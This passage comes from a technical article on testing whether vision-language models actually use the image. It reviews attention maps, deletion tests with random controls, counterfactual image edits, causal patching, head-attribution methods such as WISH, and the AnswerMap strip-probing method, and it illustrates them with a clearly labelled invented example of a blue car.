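Whether an attention map finds the object depends on which heads it uses, as well as which layers. *AnswerMap* notes that locating objects from attention requires first finding the few heads that do so, and cites a second paper by Kang's group, *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs a Few Attention Heads for Visual Grounding* (2025). Wahba and colleagues also cite Schaumlöffel and colleagues, who found that a small subset of heads contributes to classifying and locating objects.

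A head that attends to an object need not affect what the model writes about it. This is why Wahba and colleagues rank heads by their estimated effect on the word, as mentioned earlier. Let *R* be the set of image tokens to block, α<sub>j</sub> the head's attention weight on token *j*, and *g<sub>j</sub>* the gradient of the word's score with respect to that weight. The estimated fall in the score is

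$$\Delta\approx\frac{\sum_{j\in R}\alpha_j\,(g_j-\bar g)}{1-\sum_{j\in R}\alpha_j},\qquad \bar g=\sum_k\alpha_k\,g_k$$

where the second sum runs over all tokens, text included. Subtracting *ḡ* and dividing by the remaining attention account for the growth of the other weights when some are blocked.

Suppose a head gives 0.4 of its attention to the image, with a gradient of 2, and 0.6 to text, with a gradient of 0.5. Then *ḡ* is 1.1, and the estimated fall is 0.4 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.6. Another head gives 0.9 of its attention to the image, but the gradient is 1 for image and text alike. Its estimated fall is 0, because the text would supply the same support once the image was blocked. A ranking by attention to the image would put the second head first. (In their actual ranking, Wahba and colleagues count only the image tokens that support the word.)

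In tests on six models, actually blocking the selected heads' attention to the image affected the word more than blocking heads chosen by any of five other criteria.

The resulting maps also matched the named objects better. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the overlap between the map and the object's outline (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 14.2 per cent for ordinary attention and 30.0 per cent for the new maps. The new maps covered more of the object, but most of their brightness still fell outside it, and the share inside rose only from 30.2 to 32.7 per cent. The choice of heads can't explain all of the improvement in overlap, because the new maps also plot gradients instead of attention weights and smooth out isolated bright patches.

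### What happens when the highlighted region is removed?

A map can match an object's outline perfectly without showing what the model relied on. A more direct check is to remove the highlighted region from the image and see whether the answer changes. This requires a control that removes a random region of the same size, because any damage to an image can lower accuracy.

Mann and colleagues masked the 30 per cent of image patches that had received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and by 11.3 in PaliGemma, which they take as evidence that attention is causally necessary. However, they report no comparison with masking random patches. Masking that much of an image would probably lower accuracy whichever patches were chosen, so the result doesn't show that the attended patches mattered more than others.

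Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, did include that comparison, and their result is the most striking of its kind. On V\*, the test with small objects in large photographs, their model scored as follows:

| What they masked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.8% |
| Random regions | 77.7% |
| The same number of highly attended regions | 36.5% |

The map clearly highlighted the regions that the questions required, but it came from a component that Zhu and colleagues had added to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, not from a language model's ordinary attention. The component searches the image for evidence on each sub-question and inserts what it finds into the model's reasoning. Training rewarded the component when its attention resembled a map from another vision model, provided that the answer was correct. Because it was trained to highlight relevant regions, we can infer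 little from its success about maps from models without such training.

The test also doesn't show that the information in the answer came through the added component. The language model could still read the image tokens directly, and the original model scored 79.6 per cent without the component. If the masks covered the relevant object, accuracy would fall whichever part of the system normally reads it.

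*AnswerMap* tested ordinary attention maps in a similar way, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B. It divided each image into 64 cells, greyed out the eight cells where the map was brightest, and counted how many previously correct answers changed. The occlusion method in the table greys out one cell at a time and scores each cell by the effect.

| Source of the map | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
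|---|---|---|
| Attention, selected layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Attention combined with gradients | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| *AnswerMap* | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Random region | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On TextVQA, where the answer is usually printed in one place in the image, removing the region that attention highlighted changed more than twice as many answers as removing a random one. Blurring the region instead of greying it out gave nearly the same result. On GQA, which asks about objects and their relations, removing the highlighted region changed no more answers than removing a random one.

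GQA answers might be hard to change because the evidence is spread over the picture. That can't be the whole explanation, since removing the regions chosen by the last three methods changed 17 to 22 per cent of the answers. There were regions that mattered, and raw attention didn't find them. (Occlusion has an advantage here, because it builds its map by doing on a small scale what the test does on a larger one.)

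*AnswerMap* attributes the poor results to attention sinks. This is plausible for the deletion test, because five sinks in different parts of the background could take up five of the eight cells, leaving only three for the object. Zhang and colleagues' cleaned maps, which located objects far better in models with strong sinks, might therefore do better in this test too.

In another test in the same paper, the model had to point at an object from a description, and the researchers checked whether the attention map gave that point a higher value than a random point. The map from the selected layer of Qwen3-VL-4B did so only 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. A few sinks can't explain this, because the score depends on how many places outrank the object, not on how high their values are. If five of 500 image tokens are sinks, they can lower the score by only about one percentage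 point.

The choice of layer is a more likely cause. The selected layer had done best in the researchers' sweep, but even the last layer did better in this test, at 46 per cent. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the selected layer reached 63 per cent. Liu and colleagues reached 79 to 85 per cent in other models, although they compared their maps with boxes drawn by people instead of the model's own pointing. The weak result for Qwen3-VL-4B therefore shows that a badly chosen layer can be misleading, but it does not show that attention never locates the object.

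Even a well-chosen map may pass a deletion test for one image and fail it for the next. *AnswerMap* cites a study of this problem, *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (2026), by Song, Wang and colleagues. According to *AnswerMap*'s summary, faithfulness varies from input to input, and often none of the attended regions is necessary by itself. The earlier photograph with two dogs is an example. A benchmark average would then mix images for which the map identifies something essential with images for which it doesn't, so the average can't show whether any single map is faithful.

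A region can also matter to an answer that is wrong. After Qwen3-VL-4B had said that an object was present, *AnswerMap* deleted the part of the image that was brightest in its map. This changed 41.0 per cent of the answers when the object was there and 69.5 per cent when it was not. Deleting a random region changed 1.4 and 11.2 per cent, respectively. The false claims were less stable under both kinds of deletion, but most still depended on a particular part of the image, perhaps something that resembled the missing object.

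## How can one test whether a model used the image?

In an invented example, a user shows a 32-layer model a photograph of a blue car under an open sky and asks, "What colour is the car?" The model answers "Blue". In layers 21 to 32, only 2 per cent of the last prompt token's attention goes to the image, and someone concludes that the model did not use the photograph and guessed a common colour.

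Changing the photograph can refute this conclusion without access to the model's internals. Internal tests are for finding out how information about the colour reached the answer.

### State the claim

"The model ignored the image" could mean that the last prompt token attended little to the 576 image tokens in layers 21 to 32, averaged over heads, which the attention weights already show. It could also mean that the model would have been just as likely to say "Blue" if the car had been another colour, which still needs testing.

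One must also specify which answer word is being tested. If the model writes "The car is blue", the attention weights used to predict "blue" are those at "is", the preceding word. The model may read some of the relevant image information even earlier. Wahba and colleagues found that when models wrote "a" in "a horse", the map for "a" already tended to highlight the horse. If the answer has several tokens, the test should cover all of them, since different answers such as "120" and "128" may begin with the same token. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) therefore sums the log-probabilities of every token in the answer.

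### Change the photograph

Removing the image is the simplest test, and it works well for a whole set of questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 40 to 69 per cent of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5 to 9 per cent without it.

Removing the image is less informative about a single answer. A model may guess "Blue" without the photograph but read the colour when it has the photograph. Results in *AnswerMap* suggest that this happens. Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered some questions about text in photographs even with the whole image deleted. When it had the image, greying out the region highlighted by the map changed 22 per cent of those answers, compared with 2.4 per cent for a random region.

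A more direct test is to change the image and keep the question fixed, as *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) argues. It audits eight systems this way, including two controls that never receive an image. It finds that the systems were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the relevant region, so confidence can't replace the test.

In the example, we recolour the car red and leave everything else alone. The probability of "red" rises from 0.03 to 0.92, while recolouring the sky makes no difference. The answer therefore depended on the colour of the car, so the model used the image, even if the attention map is dark.

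If the answer had stayed "Blue", we would need to check its probability. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) points out that a prediction can stay the same after the model's internal support for it has weakened substantially. A fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.55 would show that the photograph had some influence. The same study replaced an object in the image with a different one and asked whether the original was there. LLaVA-1.5-7B still said yes in 63 per cent of cases and Qwen3-VL-4B in 27 per cent. Replacing the object did not change these answers, but the models may still have relied on the rest of the scene.

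An unchanged answer can also be a coincidence, especially when there are few plausible answers. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reduces this risk by degrading the image step by step and counting an answer as insensitive only if it stays the same throughout. Even then, the cause may be that the image tokens never contained the detail, rather than that the language model failed to use it.

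### Inspect the heads and their contributions

The 2 per cent is an average over heads, so a single head could still attend strongly to the image. The next step is to look at each head separately.

Suppose one head in layer 24 gives the image 0.40 of its attention, including 0.35 to two patches of sky and only 0.02 to the car. The sky patches attract attention whatever the question, and they have massive activations and short value vectors, so they are sinks. The key edit described earlier would remove them from the map.

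We then compute how much each image token's contribution raises the score of "blue" relative to "red". With probabilities of 0.90 for "blue" and 0.03 for "red", the two scores differ by ln(0.90/0.03), or 3.4. If all the image tokens together add 0.1 to this difference in layers 21 to 32, very little information about the colour reaches the last token directly from the image tokens in those layers. It could still have reached the last token in earlier layers or through other tokens.

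### Cut the attention, with a control

When we block the last token from attending to the image in all 32 layers, the probability of "blue" falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. The last token evidently doesn't need to read the image directly. The answer still depends on the image, as we saw with the red car.

If we instead block the question tokens from attending to the image, the probability falls to 0.40. The drop could come from missing information or from the disturbance to the remaining attention weights, so we repeat the test with attention merging. A return to about 0.90 would suggest that the disturbance caused the drop. If the probability is 0.45, most of the drop is due to missing information.

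As another control, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) replace the keys and values of the image tokens with averages over 100 other photographs in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. The head can still attend to something that resembles an image, but it gets no information about the original image.

### Patch from a run with a different image

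The recoloured photograph also serves for causal patching. We run the model on the red car and copy some of its internal vectors into the run on the blue car. The invented results are as follows:

| Vectors copied from the red-car run | Probability of "blue" | Probability of "red" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Image tokens, at the input | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Image tokens, layers 21 to 32 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
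| Question tokens, layers 21 to 32 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

Copying all the image tokens at the input should have the same effect as changing the photograph, so it checks that the procedure works. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), copying them recovered 98 to 100 per cent of the difference between the two runs.

Copying the question tokens changes the answer to "red", with a restoration score of 0.87. By layer 21, these tokens held the colour and the answer followed them, while the image tokens no longer mattered. The 2 per cent was measured correctly, but it came from layers in which the model no longer needed the image. (Real models may handle colour differently, as the experiment with blue and yellow bananas suggested.)

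The choice of the second run affects what the patch can show. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds random noise to all the image tokens instead of using a second photograph. Training did not include such noisy vectors, so a patch might restore the right answer just by bringing them back to a normal range. If the second run uses a photograph of a red car instead, the patch has to supply the specific colour to restore the right answer.

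One should also patch in both directions, because a component that favours "red" regardless of the picture could turn "blue" into "red" but not the reverse. *Projective Steering* guards against this bias by making both answers equally common. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) also patches in both directions, but between runs with the same picture and different prompts. For instance, the picture may show a blue strawberry, with one prompt calling for the visible colour and the other for the usual colour. If the answer changes, the copied vector may have carried the choice between the visible and the usual colour, not the colour itself.

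A patch can also move more than one kind of information. The question tokens might carry the car's colour, or only its location, which the last token then uses to find the colour. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* separates such possibilities by choosing pairs in which each would produce a different answer. In our example, the second photograph could have its red car on the right, where the first has a yellow one. An answer of "red" would then mean that the patch carried a colour, and "yellow" that it carried a location. The study also compares the heads it selects with as many random heads from the same layers, on pairs not used in the selection.

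### Check for a second route

The probability of "blue" was still 0.45 when the question tokens were cut off from the image. If it is 0.25 without any photograph, some information about the colour must have taken another route. The last token may attend directly to the image as a fallback, so we cut off both the question tokens and the last token at once. A fall to about 0.25 would suggest that these two routes account for the effect of the image. If the probability stayed at 0.45, some other token would have to be involved.

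Kim and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B for the main object in a photograph and found that image information went to tokens of the prompt template, specifically the final colon and parts of the word "ASSISTANT", which marks the start of the reply. No significant image information went to the words of the question. When only three of these template tokens had access to the image, 97.7 per cent of the answer's score remained, measured with only the most important attention heads active. A test that blocks the question tokens and the last token but not the rest of the template could therefore miss a route from the image to the answer.

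### WISH: estimating the effect of each head

Blocking tokens in each head separately for every word takes many computations, so *WISH* instead uses the gradient estimate given in the previous section. Each token's support for a word is its attention weight times its gradient. The estimated fall in the word's score is the support the head loses from the blocked tokens, minus the support it gains as its attention weights on the other tokens grow.

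Suppose a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the car, 0.2 to the sky and 0.5 to text, and the gradients for "blue" are 4, −1 and 1 respectively. Blocking the whole image removes 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 and doubles the weight on text, which adds 0.5, so the estimated fall is 0.5. Blocking only the car removes 1.2 and adds (0.3/0.7) × 0.3 = 0.13, so the estimated fall is 1.07. *WISH* counts only the tokens that support the word because a head with strong evidence both for and against it could otherwise score near zero.

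*WISH* then keeps the top-ranked heads, up to the point where the scores level off. For objects named in captions, it kept an average of 57 to 71 heads out of more than 1,000, depending on the model and dataset.

Wahba and colleagues stopped these heads from attending to the image at the position that predicts the word. Across their six models, the word's log-probability fell by 0.21 to 0.88 on one set of photographs (a 19 to 59 per cent drop in probability) and by 0.53 to 1.75 on another (41 to 83 per cent). Blocking the same number of random heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04. The best of five other ways of choosing heads had about two thirds of the effect of *WISH*. Choosing the heads that attended most to the image, or most to the object itself, had at most 37 per cent of the effect.

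This is good evidence that *WISH* finds heads that matter for the direct route. But both the estimate and the test cover only the information that passes directly from the image to the predicting token. In the car example, the colour had passed into the question tokens, so *WISH* could produce a neat outline of the car from heads that contributed little to the answer.

The linear approximation seems accurate. In all six models, its ranking of heads had a correlation of at least 0.999 with the ranking from exact knockouts for the median word. But those knockouts recomputed only the head's own layer and estimated the word's score from the vector at that point, so they left out whatever later layers do with the head's output. When Wahba and colleagues ranked heads by their exact effect on the final probability, the maps overlapped less with the named objects, by 8 to 16 percentage points. This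 shows that the two effects differ, but not that the ranking whose maps overlap more with the objects is more faithful.

The estimate saves little time on a single word, taking 65 to 107 milliseconds compared with 95 to 154 for the exact single-layer knockouts. With about 1,000 words processed together, it was 11 to 13 times as fast as the knockouts.

In the four newer models, the maps' brightest spot was on the named object for just 22 to 39 per cent of words. The figure was 68 to 77 per cent for EAGLE, a method that searches for the image regions that most affect the word. But EAGLE ran the model more than 4,000 times per word and took at least 2,600 times as long as making the maps.

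### Attribution to heads that share the work

Blocking one head at a time fails when several heads can do the same job. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kim and colleagues found that for 80 per cent of photographs, no single head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the answer's score. They therefore switched off many heads together. For each photograph, they replaced the image information in a random 75 per cent of heads with averages, recorded the score of the correct answer, and repeated this 10,000 times. They then fitted a linear model:

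$$\hat\pi=b+\sum_h\theta_h x_h$$

Here *x<sub>h</sub>* is 1 if head *h* still has access to the image and 0 if not, and θ<sub>h</sub> is the credit the head receives. The score π is scaled to be 1 with all heads on and 0 with all heads off.

Suppose the model can name the object if either of two heads can read the image. Switching off either head alone changes nothing, so both look useless. In the random runs, each head is on a quarter of the time. The average score is 1 when a given head is on and 0.25 when it is off, so the regression credits each head with 0.75. This identifies both heads, but the linear model predicts a score of 1.56 with both on, although the true score is 1.

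Across ten models, the linear model explained at least 77 per cent of the variation in runs that Kim and colleagues had held back. Those runs also had three quarters of the heads switched off, so the fit doesn't show how well the linear model describes normal operation. More convincingly, when they switched heads back on in order of credit, they needed fewer heads to restore 80 per cent of the score than when they ranked heads by attention to the image or by single-head knockout. The credits had no significant correlation with attention to the image.

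The method takes about 0.81 GPU-hours per photograph, or about 160 for 200 photographs. The researchers applied it only to naming the main object, and different attention heads may matter for counting or reading text.

### Masking individual image tokens

One can measure the importance of image tokens in a similar way. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correlation*, set one image token to zero without moving the others and measure how much the log-probability of a chosen answer word *y* changes:

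$$I_j=\big|\log p(y\mid\text{all tokens})-\log p(y\mid\text{token } j=0)\big|$$

If zeroing a patch on the car lowers the probability of "blue" from 0.90 to 0.60, its importance is 0.41. A patch whose removal raised the probability from 0.60 to 0.90 would have the same importance, because the measure does not distinguish tokens that support the answer from tokens that oppose it.

Calculating the exact importance of every image token in LLaVA-1.5 takes 576 extra runs per question. Zheng and colleagues want these scores to decide which tokens to prune, so they estimate them from gradients in the early layers and then correct for systematic differences between parts of the image. To check the estimates, they computed the exact importance of 32 tokens for each of 200 questions.

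| Method | Rank correlation with exact importance | Share of the 8 most important tokens found |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.25 | 40.4% |
| Early gradient | 0.59 | 67.5% |
| Early gradient, corrected | 0.67 | 73.9% |
| Gradient through the whole model | 0.76 | 81.8% |

Random selection would find 25 per cent of the important tokens, so attention was better than chance but much worse than the gradients. The early estimate has to predict the answer word from a vector in layer 9, and this prediction matched the model's final one in only 64 per cent of cases. The correlation was 0.74 when the two predictions matched and 0.55 when they didn't.

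The exact measure has problems too. A vector of zeros isn't a natural image token, and deleting the token instead gives a somewhat different ranking (a correlation of 0.82). Like other tests that remove one token at a time, the exact measure underrates patches that show the same thing as each other.

### AnswerMap: asking about strips of the image

*AnswerMap* needs only the probabilities of the model's answers, so it also works on some commercial models. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip by itself, and asks whether the thing in question is present. The value of each cell in the map is the product of two probabilities of "yes":

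$$M_{rc}=p_r^{\text{row}}\;p_c^{\text{column}}$$

If the sixth row has a probability of 0.9 and the third column has a probability of 0.8, the cell where they cross gets 0.72. A cell in the same column whose row has a probability of 0.05 gets 0.04.

An eight-by-eight map takes 16 runs, compared with 65 for greying out one cell at a time. With Qwen3-VL-4B, this took 0.4 seconds instead of 1.8. When the model pointed at an object from a description, the map ranked that place above a random one 82 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for the slower method. With a blank image or a photograph from another example, the map found the place no better than chance, so the location came from the image, not the wording.

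The multiplication causes errors when there are two matching objects. With one car at the top left and another at the bottom right, the map also lights up the empty top right and bottom left. Narrow strips are also a problem because they are unusual inputs and contain too little context. Agreement with the model's pointing was best with six strips in each direction and had mostly disappeared with 40.

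A more basic limitation is that the map is built from answers to new questions. It shows where the model recognises a car, but a model that called every car blue could produce the same map. *AnswerMap* describes reliance on the image as guaranteed by construction. This is true of a location computed from the map, but not of the model's original answer. The height of the map's peak didn't predict whether that answer had needed the image (an AUC of 0.49, where guessing gives 0.5).
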